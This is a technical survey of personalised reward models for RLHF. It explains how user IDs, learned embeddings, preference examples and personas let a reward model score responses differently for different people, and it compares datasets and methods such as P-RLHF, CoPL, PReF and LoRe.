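# Representing individual users in personalised reward models: user IDs, preference examples and persona descriptions

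## Why a reward model needs to know whose preference it predicts

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to responses to a prompt. Developers of large language models train it to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most reward models give a response the same score for every reader. A personalised reward model can score the same response differently for different people, so it needs some representation of each person. This can be a label with its own learned parameters, a record of the person's earlier choices, or a description in words.

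### From choices to scores

Nobody can write down what makes a response good in a form that a training algorithm could use, so developers use a reward model in place of human judgement. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, call it a proxy for a human utility function that is intangible, inconsistent and often inaccessible. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, describe the standard method. Developers fine-tune a language model on example responses, train a reward model on people's choices, and then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, merge the last two steps and leave the reward model implicit in the language model, but they make the same assumptions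 about users.

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt x with two responses, y1 and y2, one of which a person has marked as the better. To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training searches for the r that makes the recorded choices most probable by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), summed over all pairs. The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

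### What pooling does to disagreement

Suppose that 60% of users prefer a short answer to a question and 40% prefer a long one. A pooled reward model learns from everyone's choices together, with no information about who made them. Let d be its score for the short answer minus its score for the long one, so that σ(d) is the predicted probability that a user prefers the short answer. The average loss, −0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(d)), is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This prediction matches the population exactly, but the model ranks the short answer first for everyone, which is wrong for 40% of users. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of d more precise without correcting the ranking for those users.

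Li and colleagues prove that, in general, a pooled model flexible enough to fit its training data gives each response in a pair a probability equal to the share of annotators who chose it, so its ranking follows the majority vote. They trace this to an assumption of "preference uniformity", under which every user has the same probability of preferring one response to another. They think this assumption may be reasonable for factuality or safety, but less so for style. Li and colleagues also show that the model's error is larger for the minority. In the example, the model gives the short answer a probability of 0.6. The error is 0.6 for someone who always wants the long answer, whose true probability of choosing the short one is 0, and 0.4 for someone who always wants the short answer. If the majority grows to 90%, the errors become 0.9 and 0.1.

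Picking answers at random does not let a pooled reward model satisfy users who disagree. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe a question on which users split 51% to 49%. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while giving each answer in proportion to its popularity leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

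A score gap of 0.41 is also ambiguous. It would be the same if every user picked the short answer 60% of the time, and then there would be nothing to personalise. Barreto and colleagues separate the two cases with a game in which a player chooses between two responses and wins if a randomly drawn user prefers the chosen one. Let p(h) be the probability that user h prefers y1. A player who must choose before learning who the user is can win at most max(E[p(h)], 1 − E[p(h)]) of the time, where E is the average over users. A player who learns the user first can win E[max(p(h), 1 − p(h))] of the time, which is never less. Suppose that 60% of users prefer short answers and pick the short one 80% of the time, while the other 40% prefer long answers and pick the short one 20% of the time. The average is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The uninformed player wins 56% of rounds and the informed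 one 80%, so knowing the user raises the win rate by 24 percentage points. If every user picks the short answer 60% of the time, both players win 60% of rounds and knowing the user makes no difference.

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this difference the room for personalisation, which extends from a pooled model's performance up to the consistency of people's own choices. They suspect that this consistency does not exceed 90%, but the figure is a guess from survey research, because preference datasets rarely record the same person answering the same question twice.

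### Adding the user to the formula

The remedy is to let the score depend on a user representation, written z:

P(y1 preferred to y2 | z) = σ(r(x, y1 | z) − r(x, y2 | z))

In the last example, the model can now learn a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), about +1.39, for users who like short answers and −1.39 for those who like long ones. The loss function does not change. The data need one more column, with an ID for the person who made each choice, which can be an anonymous number. Barreto and colleagues point out that whoever collected the choices already had this information.

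Dong and colleagues note that training a separate reward model for each user would in theory be optimal, given enough data from each person. People seldom supply enough. A single model that takes a user representation z as input can apply what it has learned from one user to another with similar taste.

Information about the user can come from three sources. A user identifier is an arbitrary label, such as "user 17", so the model can learn about user 17 only from that user's pairs during training. Preference examples are a user's earlier pairs, which the model receives when it scores a response, so they can come from a user who wasn't in the training data. A stated persona consists of the user's own words, given as survey answers or a self-description.

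The source of information about a user is separate from the format in which the model receives it, though the literature often conflates the two. Past choices can take at least three formats. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder that compresses a handful of preference pairs into a vector. Dong and colleagues test a method that finds the three earlier pairs most similar to the current prompt and adds them to the prompt as text. A language model can also use the choices to write a description of the person's taste (an inferred persona). Identifiers can take different formats too. Li and colleagues learn a vector for each one, while Dong and colleagues test another method that puts the identifier in front of the prompt as text.

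A persona that a user writes and one inferred from their choices are both paragraphs of text, but they can contain different information, because the user writes only what they think to mention. If a text persona outperforms a vector, the cause may be the format, or the text may have contained more information. Researchers can tell which only by comparing a persona and a vector built from the same source.

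### New prompts and new people

A personalised reward model can be tested for two abilities, which Barreto and colleagues call intra-user and inter-user generalisation. Doing well on one is little evidence of doing well on the other. Intra-user generalisation means predicting what a seen user, someone whose choices were in the training data, will prefer on new prompts and responses. Inter-user generalisation means predicting the choices of anyone in the population, including unseen users, who contributed no training data.

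*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) divides its data into four parts: training pairs from seen users, test pairs from the same users, a small set of labelled pairs from unseen users, and test pairs from those unseen users. The model needs the small set to learn the unseen users' preferences. In one experiment, this set has 9 pairs for each unseen user, compared with 45 for each seen user.

What a test score measures depends on how the data are split into training and test sets. A conversation turn with four responses yields several pairs that share a prompt, and often a chosen response, so a random split would put near-copies of the training pairs into the test set. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) therefore hold out whole turns in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. Verhoeven and colleagues, who studied what reward models memorise, hold out whole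 users so that no user's preferences appear in both sets.

Unseen users are harder to model for several reasons. An identifier doesn't help, because the model has learned no parameters for it. In Li and colleagues' framework, such a user gets a generic embedding and, without any text about them, an impersonal answer. Any other representation has to rely on little evidence, much of it unrelated to taste. If everybody prefers correct answers to wrong ones, a new user's preference for a correct answer doesn't distinguish them from anyone else. The model must also have been trained on enough different people to recognise the new user's kind of taste. Extra comparisons from the same few raters cannot fully make up for a shortage of raters, as a bound by Barreto and colleagues makes precise.

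A reward model can also mispredict the preferences of users in its training data. Someone who wants short answers about cooking may want long ones about a diagnosis, and the model will not learn this from training pairs about recipes.

### The datasets

Experiments on personalisation need data that link each choice to a person and include several choices from each person. *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that few datasets meet these requirements. The same few are therefore used throughout the literature, and more than half of them have simulated users.

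For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, partly about values and controversial subjects, and rate each response on a slider that recorded a number from 1 to 100. Each rating links to a pseudonymous ID and to a profile with demographics, stated preferences and a short self-description. Only one person judged each prompt, so PRISM contains no cases of two people disagreeing over the same pair of responses.

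Community Alignment, also from real people, fills that gap because at least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces the dataset and reports that 21 language models gave such similar responses to everyday prompts that they matched the values of only 41% of the people surveyed. A reader's choice can't show that they are religious if none of the candidate responses appeals to a religious reader. The researchers therefore prompted one model to write several responses that represent diverse values, and asked annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to pick the best of four.

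Reddit TL;DR contains Reddit posts, pairs of summaries, and the ID of the worker who compared each pair. The workers were real people but hardly a cross-section of opinion. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed them which summary the researchers preferred in some comparisons, and kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

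The remaining datasets use simulated users. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defined three dimensions for the P-SOUPS dataset, each with two opposite preferences: simple or expert, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4 then chose between responses, with instructions to follow one preference at a time.

Poddar and colleagues made Pets as a toy test. GPT-4 wrote sentences about birds, dogs, cats and rabbits. Two groups of users both like birds best and rabbits least, but they disagree over dogs and cats. Only the comparison between dogs and cats, one of six possible pairs, identifies a user's group, and the researchers drew every example describing a user from that pair. A real new user's first few choices may not include a comparison that reveals their group.

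The same team built UltraFeedback-P-2 and UltraFeedback-P-4 from an existing collection of AI-rated responses. Each simulated user prefers the response rated higher on one criterion. The criteria in P-2 are helpfulness and honesty, and P-4 adds instruction following and truthfulness. The team removed pairs from P-2 if the two users agreed or had no preference, and from P-4 if all four agreed. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) still uses both datasets.

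In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) scored strong responses from eight language models with ten existing reward models. They defined each simulated user as a random set of weights on those ten scores, so an experimenter can create as many users as they want. They do not claim that these users closely resemble people.

| Dataset | Who chose | Users | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real people | 1,500 | About 57,900 preference pairs |
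| Community Alignment | Real people | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons, median 67 per person |
| Reddit TL;DR | Real hired workers | The 5 most active, in Dong and colleagues' version | About 179,000 samples |
| P-SOUPS | GPT-4 with an instructed preference | 6, in Dong and colleagues' version | About 53,000 samples |
| Pets | A fixed order of animals | 2 groups | 100 sentences for each of 4 animals |
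| UltraFeedback-P-2 | The higher rating on one criterion | 2 | About 4,000 pairs per user |
| UltraFeedback-P-4 | The higher rating on one criterion | 4 | About 7,500 pairs per user |
| PersonalLLM | Weighted mixes of ten reward models | Any number | 10,402 prompts with 8 responses each |

The room for personalisation varies widely between these datasets. Dong and colleagues measured how often the majority's choice matched each user's own, which is the accuracy a perfect pooled model would reach. Depending on the user, it matched 81% to 87% of the time on TL;DR, 51% to 59% on P-SOUPS, and 33% to 93% on PersonalLLM, where a pooled model would therefore do worse than chance for some users. On UltraFeedback-P-2 the figure is 50% by construction, because the two users disagree on every pair that remains. A personalised model would not have to be very good to beat a perfect pooled model by 40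 points on UltraFeedback-P-2, but on TL;DR even a 10-point gain would be impossible if people are at most 90% consistent. This limit does not apply to simulated users, whose choices follow a fixed rule. On the real choices in PRISM and Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from modelling individuals.

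## User identifiers and learned user embeddings

A user identifier is the least information a dataset can record about a person. Developers can train a separate reward model for each identifier, include the identifier in the prompt, or give each identifier its own vector and train the vectors along with the model. Identifiers are still in use, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes persistent identifiers and logs of past interactions as the usual basis of personalised reward models.

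### Separate models and identifiers in the prompt

When every user has a separate reward model, the identifier only determines which model to run. Dong and colleagues trained each model from Llama 2 7B on one user's preference pairs, using the standard Bradley-Terry loss. One user's choices don't affect another user's model, which protects people with unusual taste. For the PersonalLLM user who most often disagrees with the majority, a separate model captured the preferences well, while a shared model with a learned vector for each user captured them only partly.

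The drawback is that each model has to learn everything from one person's data, including what everyone agrees on. Training on one person can also damage what a model has already learned. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was good at judging safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on individual users, and tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. Its accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% after training on the simulated users of PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, but hardly changed after training on TL;DR, where users mostly agree.

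Writing the identifier into the prompt requires only one model and no new parameters. The developer puts "user 17" in front of the prompt, and the model processes it like any other text. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites P5, a recommendation model that applies the same idea by using user IDs as tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input.

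Dong and colleagues' version failed to learn the users' preferences on P-SOUPS, and more training data did not help. They attribute this to the strong disagreement between users in that dataset. The format may also contribute, because "user 1" and "user 2" are nearly identical as text, yet the model has to give the same response opposite scores for the two users.

### A learned vector for each identifier

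Personalized-RLHF (P-RLHF), a 2024 framework by Li and colleagues, avoids this problem by giving each identifier an input that training can adjust freely. A language model first converts every token into a vector of d numbers, where d is 4,096 in Llama 3 8B. P-RLHF places extra vectors, usually ten, in front of the prompt's vectors. These extra vectors don't correspond to any word, and training sets their values directly, a technique known as soft prompting. Together, the extra vectors for one user form that user's embedding.

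In the simplest version, the embedding of user i is

e_i = e_0 + o_i

where e_0 is the same for everyone and o_i is a personal offset. The shared part can represent what most users want, such as accurate answers, so the offset only has to represent how user i differs from them.

A second version builds each embedding from a small stock of shared ones:

e_i = V · w_i

Here V contains K shared embeddings and w_i contains K weights for user i. With K = 2 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the user's embedding is 80% of the first shared embedding plus 20% of the second. Li and colleagues call this version cluster-based, because users would fall into distinct clusters if each user's weight were all on one shared embedding. Each user adds only K weights to learn, and every user's choices help train V. LoRe also gives each user K weights but, as Eldagla and colleagues explain, applies them to shared scoring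 directions rather than to the model's input.

To train a reward model with these embeddings, Li and colleagues use a loss with two terms. For a pair in which user i chose y1 over y2, it is

−α log σ(r(x, y1 | e_i) − r(x, y2 | e_i)) − (1 − α) log σ(r(x, y1 | e_0) − r(x, y2 | e_0))

Each pair therefore enters the loss twice, once with the user's own embedding and once with the generic embedding e_0. The second term is the loss of a pooled reward model, so e_0 comes to represent the average user. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms, and Li and colleagues mostly use 0.5.

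With α = 1, the second term disappears and nothing determines e_0. Adding any vector to e_0 and subtracting it from every offset would not change any e_i, so predictions for seen users would stay the same. This probably explains why accuracy for users without their own embedding fluctuated wildly during training in Li and colleagues' tests with α = 1.

In their experiments, Li and colleagues didn't train a separate reward model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself to raise the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, measured against its starting point. The score is then implicit in the language model's probabilities:

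r(x, y | e_i) = β log(π(y | x, e_i) / π_start(y | x))

Here π is the probability the trained model gives to a response, π_start is the probability before training, and β is a constant. The full expression has one more term, which cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of a short summary for user 17 and halves that of a long one, the score gap is 0.5 × ln 4, or about 0.69. The model therefore predicts that user 17 prefers the short summary with a probability of two thirds.

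### Opposite preferences on TL;DR

Li and colleagues first tested P-RLHF on the ten most active workers in TL;DR, replacing their real choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The training data had 23,299 comparisons, or about 2,300 per worker, and the model received no information about the workers except their IDs. The table shows how often each model gave the preferred summary the higher implicit score.

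| Workers | Ordinary DPO, pooled choices | P-RLHF, personal offsets | P-RLHF, 5 shared embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven who prefer longer summaries | 75% | 89% | 89% |
| Three who prefer shorter summaries | 25% | 94% | 95% |
| Unseen workers | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The embeddings solved the problem of the outvoted minority for seen workers but did not help unseen workers, even though their choices followed the same two rules. A generic preference for the longer summary would have been right for only 64% of the unseen workers' comparisons. The gain for seen workers persisted when Li and colleagues raised the number of workers to 40.

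A single extra vector per user worked almost as well as ten, with an accuracy of 89% across the ten workers instead of 91%. Reducing the number of shared embeddings to two did more harm. Accuracy for the minority fell to 51% and varied greatly between the three workers. Training probably failed to find the right solution, since two embeddings should be enough to represent two opposite tastes.

As Li and colleagues had predicted, their trained model wrote long summaries for the majority and empty ones for the three minority workers. If a user always picks the shorter summary, the Bradley-Terry formula can only match a probability of 100% with an infinite score gap, so the ideal response under the rule has zero length. The training data contained no empty summaries, so the model had extrapolated from the choices it was trained on. Li and colleagues count this as a success, and it does show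 that the embedding captured the preference. It also shows a danger of taking pairwise choices literally, because a real person who picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary.

The test was also easy because the simulated workers never contradicted themselves and every comparison between summaries of different lengths revealed their preference. The six simulated users of P-SOUPS were similarly consistent, with more than 8,000 comparisons each. With GPT-4 as the judge, P-RLHF's responses beat those of ordinary DPO about 91% of the time on average. P-RLHF also won 70% of comparisons with its starting model when that model's prompt included the user's preference. However, the starting model had no preference training, so this result can't separate the benefit of the embeddings from that of the training.

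### Real participants in PRISM

On PRISM, Li and colleagues used people's real choices, but far fewer per person. They trained on 6,431 samples, about four for each of the dataset's 1,500 participants. The average is somewhat higher for participants seen in training, because some were kept for testing. P-RLHF and ordinary DPO both received the participants' demographics and stated preferences as text, so an advantage for P-RLHF should come from the embeddings.

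GPT-4o judged which response each participant would prefer, based on their profile, their feedback on the conversation and their choices on other turns. It chose P-RLHF's response over ordinary DPO's in 64% of samples with personal offsets, 62% with ten shared embeddings and 66% with a hundred.

These figures come from 76 samples and 20 people. Even if all the samples were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. The gap between a hundred shared embeddings and personal offsets is one sample, although Li and colleagues conclude that the cluster-based version works best on PRISM. They also counted ties as wins for both sides, so two equally good models would each score above 50% if the judge declared any ties. Ten of the 20 people were unseen users, for whom P-RLHF had only the generic embedding.

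Li and colleagues also trained a version without the text profiles. It won 51% of the same 76 samples against ordinary DPO, which is no evidence of a gain, and 65% in a larger test with 70 users and 256 conversation turns. The larger test is better evidence, but it relies on the same kind of judge. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o was given a participant's profile and asked to pick that person's favourite among four conversations. It was right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Li and colleagues' judge had more information, because it was also given the participant's other choices.

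*PRISM-X* trained the cluster-based version of P-RLHF, with ten vectors per user, on the choices that people had made for PRISM in 2023, and invited the same people back in 2025 to judge the result. The 530 who returned compared four models without knowing which was which. They picked P-RLHF's first response in 31.8% of trials and that of ordinary DPO, trained on everyone's choices, in 28.5%. After longer conversations, they rated P-RLHF 1.46 points higher than DPO on a 100-point scale. Both models did clearly better than the model they started from, so most of the improvement came from training on PRISM and little from distinguishing between users. *PRISM-X* suggests that this is because different people ask about different things, so a pooled model can adapt to some of their preferences through the prompt alone.

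### When each user has made few choices

A user's own offset can be learned only from that user's pairs. In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of having few pairs per user. They created 10,000 simulated users from UltraFeedback-P, gave each 8 or 16 training pairs, and trained P-RLHF's embeddings as part of an ordinary reward model. Unlike the original UltraFeedback-P-2, their two-group version includes pairs on which both groups agree.

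| Model, using Gemma 2B | 2 groups, 8 pairs per user | 4 groups, 16 pairs per user |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 61.8% | 56.2% |
| P-RLHF, one embedding per user | 61.5% | 57.2% |
| P-RLHF, 10 shared embeddings | 61.4% | 56.8% |
| CoPL | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Separate model for each true group | 64.5% | 61.5% |

The embeddings gave almost no advantage over pooling, even though the simulated users had very simple and consistent preferences. With two groups of users, the pooled model was right on 75% of the pairs where the groups agreed and 50% of those where they disagreed. The other personalised methods in the comparison also mostly learned the preferences that all users shared.

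CoPL still gives every identifier an embedding, but computes it from a network that links each response to the users who chose or rejected it. It initialises each user's embedding randomly, then updates it with information from the responses that user judged and, through those responses, from other users who judged them. After several rounds, two users with similar taste can have similar embeddings even if they never judged the same pair.

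Choi and colleagues tested which part of CoPL produced the gain. When they replaced the network's embeddings with ordinary learned ones, accuracy in the four-group test fell from 62.6% to 56.8%, close to that of the pooled model. CoPL uses its embeddings to select among small add-on modules in the language model. When they instead inserted the network's embeddings as an extra token, much as P-RLHF does, accuracy fell only to 62.3%. The gain came from learning from similar users, and how the embedding entered the model mattered little.

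The method depends on different users judging the same responses. In the simulation, 10,000 users drew from a shared pool of about 26,000 pairs, so each pair had around three judges in the two-group test and six in the four-group test. In PRISM, only one person judged each prompt, so the network would have almost no paths between users.

### What happens with a new user

P-RLHF has no trained offset for an unseen user, so it assigns every new user identifier 0 and uses e_0. Two new users with opposite tastes therefore get the same scores unless the model also receives text about them. The section on stated personas discusses how well such text works for unseen users.

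Once a new user has made some choices, the developer can freeze the rest of the model and fit the user's embedding to those choices. Choi and colleagues did this for 100 new users in the four-group test, using 16 pairs per user and 50 training steps. P-RLHF's accuracy was 56.4%, and the pooled model's was 55.7%.

CoPL avoids the extra training by computing a new user's embedding from those of seen users. It finds seen users who liked some of the same responses as the new user and averages their embeddings, giving more weight to those whose predicted preferences match the new user's choices. This raised accuracy to 61.6%, almost as high as for seen users. An unweighted average reached 59.9%.

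When each user has a separate reward model, there is no generic user to fall back on for newcomers. Dong and colleagues tried giving each newcomer the reward model of the most similar existing user, but this was only slightly better than using a pooled model. Their version of PersonalLLM had only eight simulated users, so the most similar one may not have been very similar. CoPL, by contrast, could combine the embeddings of many users from a population of 10,000.

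### Storage and long histories

The designs also differ in how fast their storage grows with the number of users. P-RLHF with personal offsets stores (m + 1) × T_u × d numbers, where m is the number of users, T_u is the number of extra vectors per user and d is the length of each vector. The cluster-based version stores K × T_u × d numbers for the shared embeddings and K more for each user. The following totals assume a model the size of Llama 3 8B, ten vectors per user and, for the cluster-based version, K = 10.

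| Design | Parameters for 1,500 users | Parameters for 1 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | 12 trillion | 8,000 trillion |
| Identifier in the prompt | None beyond the shared model | None beyond the shared model |
| P-RLHF, personal offsets | 61 million | 41 billion |
| P-RLHF, shared embeddings | 0.4 million | 10 million |

At about 200,000 users, the table of personal offsets is as large as the language model. Separate models become impractical with far fewer users, but developers can instead share one model and store only a small set of changes, called an adapter, for each person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that adapters make it efficient to store and switch between settings for millions of users, but recommends prompts where storing parameters for each user is infeasible.

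A learned embedding has to be stored for each user, but it can take in a history of any length. It occupies the same ten positions in the input whether the user has made 20 choices or 20,000. In *PRISM-X*, a text description of a user's demographics took 175 tokens on average, and a profile that also summarised their preferences took 581. Long histories don't fit into a prompt, so a system that relies on prompts has to summarise them and lose detail. The ten vectors lose detail too, but training adjusts them to keep what helps predict the user's choices. Users also don't have to describe their taste, which helps when their choices reflect preferences they can't put into words.

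A user embedding works only with the model that learned it. *POPI* (2025) makes this point about soft prompts in general, and contrasts them with descriptions in words, which other models can read. A developer who replaces the language model therefore has to keep every user's past choices and learn all the embeddings again.

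## Shared reward features with a few weights for each user

P-RLHF's shared embeddings reduce each user to a few weights, but the weighted mixture enters the language model as input, so its effect on the score depends on every layer of the model. A factorised reward model applies the weights at the very last step. The language model rates each response on K reward features, which are the same for everyone, and the user weights determine how much each rating counts:

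r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_u = φ_1(x, y) × w_u1 + … + φ_K(x, y) × w_uK

Here φ(x, y) contains the K ratings of response y to prompt x, and w_u contains the K weights of user u.

Suppose two features measure conciseness and warmth. Response A has ratings of (0.9, 0.2) and response B has (0.3, 0.8). A user with weights (2, 1) gives A a score of 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0 and B a score of 1.4. The gap of 0.6 means a 65% chance of preferring A. For a user with weights (1, 2), the scores are 1.3 and 1.9, and the chance falls to 35%. Doubling the first user's weights to (4, 2) wouldn't change the ranking but would raise the probability to 77%, so the size of the weights reflects how consistently someone follows their taste.

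### Fitting the weights of a new user

Once the features have been learned, developers freeze them, and adding a new user only requires finding K numbers. Let Δ be the ratings of the response the user chose minus the ratings of the one they rejected. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

P(the user's choice) = σ(w_u · Δ)

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a few numbers. Its loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a false minimum, as it could when fitting a vector in the model's input.

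Barreto and colleagues, who call this architecture a reward-feature model, measured how many choices a new user has to make. They defined 13 simple properties of a response, such as its length, its share of vowels or adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated user liked or disliked each property, so 8,192 different users were possible. The model learned 32 features from the choices of 60 simulated raters, without access to the 13 properties. The researchers then fitted weights for 500 new users.

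| Choices per new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 79.0% |

A handful of choices is too few because many combinations of likes and dislikes could explain them. Each choice can at best halve the number of candidates, so singling out one of 8,192 users would take at least 13 choices. Accuracy rises little after 30 choices, although the accuracy measured at 30 has a margin of error of 8 points.

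The researchers also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten of a new user's choices in the prompt and asked them to predict another. Both performed at chance, while the reward-feature model was right about 70% of the time. The test was hard for the language models because the users had unusual preferences, such as liking vowels and disliking adverbs, whereas the reward-feature model had trained on 60 raters who judged responses by the same 13 properties. The result therefore shows the value of learning features from a population, but it is weak evidence about how well language models can infer ordinary tastes from examples. Both language models also date from 2024.

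Besides predicting a user's choices, the fitted weights can steer a language model. Barreto and colleagues had a personalised reward model and a pooled one each pick the best of up to 40 responses. As the number of candidates grew, new users preferred the personalised model's pick more often. Developers can also add features by hand, such as a safety rating.

### Learning the features

The developer trains the features and the weights of all users in the training data together. Each preference pair adjusts the shared network and the weights of the user who made the choice. Nobody has to name the features or explain their choices.

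Barreto and colleagues tried reusing the internal features of a pooled reward model instead of training new ones. They froze the model and fitted a new final layer for each new user. With ten choices per user, this did no better than the pooled model. They conclude that training without user IDs does not produce features that capture how users differ. However, the final layer had 1,024 weights, compared with 32 in the reward-feature model, so ten choices may have been too few to fit it.

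Another test used existing reward models as users. The researchers trained on all but one of them and predicted the remaining one's preferences from 50 of its choices. In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or beat both the pooled model and the refitted final layer. The researchers had first removed every example on which two or fewer of these users disagreed with the majority, so personalisation could improve predictions more than it could on the original data.

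Learning features and weights together is harder than fitting weights alone, because the score multiplies two unknowns and the loss is no longer convex. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that results varied much more between runs, especially for new users, when training started from random values. Their model, PReF, instead computes starting values from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Singular value decomposition, which approximates a large table with a few patterns, provides initial weights for the users and initial ratings for the pairs. Training then refines both, with a penalty on large weights.

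The table is useful only if several people judge the same pair. In PRISM they don't, so Shenfeld and colleagues simulated 50 judgements for each pair by having GPT-4o play PRISM's participants, based on their profiles. Their "PRISM" results therefore describe simulated preferences.

The learned features have no fixed meaning. Doubling every rating on one feature and halving everyone's weight on it would leave all predictions unchanged, and Eldagla and colleagues point out that the same is true of any reversible mixing of the features, so interpreting a single feature can be misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues instead looked for the directions along which the ratings of responses varied most, and asked GPT-4 to describe the responses at each end. It gave labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which resemble the attributes used to create the simulated users.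 On their version of PRISM, with 40 answers per new user, using more than six features brought little improvement.

### Why opposite tastes need negative weights

LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) freezes an existing reward model and uses its internal representation of each response, a vector e(x, y). This vector has 4,096 numbers in Eldagla and colleagues' tests. LoRe learns a matrix V with K columns, which gives each response K ratings, φ(x, y) = Vᵀe(x, y). Each user's scoring direction is a weighted mixture of these columns, and the user's weights must be non-negative and sum to one.

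PAL, a model that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, also describes users as mixtures. It learns several prototype preferences, each a point in a space of responses, and places a user's ideal response at a weighted average of them. The closer a response is to this ideal point, the higher its score. Although the formula looks different, it is nearly the same model. If g is the position of a response and a_u the user's ideal point, then

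−‖g − a_u‖² = 2 a_u · g − ‖g‖² − ‖a_u‖²

The last term cancels when we compare two responses, leaving a factorised score with one extra shared feature, −‖g‖², which has the same weight for every user.

If weights must be non-negative and sum to one, a model with only one feature gives every user a weight of 1, which makes it a pooled reward model. Suppose the feature measures length. Dropping the sum-to-one condition would let users differ in how strongly they prefer long answers, but a preference for short answers would still require a negative weight.

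Eldagla and colleagues demonstrated this with 60 simulated users who liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. The users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the response pairs. They compared LoRe with their own Reward Basis Decomposition, which splits each user's weights into a population average and a personal deviation and allows negative weights. With one feature, LoRe's accuracy was 51% and Reward Basis Decomposition's was 89%. The gap disappeared when LoRe had two features, because the second could be the reverse of the first. Weights of (0.9, 0.1) on a feature and its reverse are equivalent to a weight of 0.8 on the feature, and (0.1, 0.9) to −0.8.

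LoRe's constraint generally requires one more feature than signed weights would. Signed weights on two features place each user at a point on a plane. Any finite set of points on a plane fits inside a large enough triangle, so three features with non-negative weights can represent the same users. The same holds in higher dimensions. These features may not represent a new user, whose taste could be more extreme than anyone's in training and lie outside the triangle.

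Signed weights carry a different risk, because a user's few choices can happen to be unusual and give the fitted weight the wrong sign. In a model with one feature, this reverses every prediction for that user. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted a single feature with signed weights to real choices, 13 of 1,000 users had a negative weight, too few to affect the average accuracy. The reward-feature model and PReF also allow negative weights.

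### Choosing informative questions

A new user's choices reveal more if the system selects the questions. PReF asks about the pair of responses whose score gap is most uncertain given the user's earlier answers. For each earlier question s, let Δ_s be the difference in ratings between the two responses and p_s the predicted probability of the user's choice. The evidence so far is

H = Σ p_s(1 − p_s) Δ_s Δ_sᵀ + βI

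where β is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty of a possible new question with rating difference Δ is proportional to √(Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a choice with a predicted probability of 50% and about 0.05 for one with 95%, so predictable answers add little evidence.

Suppose a user has answered two questions in which one response was 0.6 higher on conciseness and 0.6 lower on warmth than the other, and picked that response in only one of them. Both weights are then estimated at zero, and each p is 50%. With β = 0.04, another question with the same differences has an uncertainty of 1.3, while a question in which one response is 0.6 higher on both features has an uncertainty of 4.2. PReF would select the question with the higher uncertainty, because the earlier answers concerned only the trade-off between conciseness and warmth and gave no evidence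 of whether the user values the two together.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, 15 selected questions were as informative as more than 40 random ones. A separate reward model trained on one user's choices reached full performance only after more than 500 comparisons.

They also tested PReF on a simulated dataset called Attributes, in which each of 84 users has two preferences drawn from seven pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal. The paper describes the scores both as win rates and as a measure of how well the model ranks responses. Chance is 50% on either measure.

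| Model | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Poddar and colleagues' encoder | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

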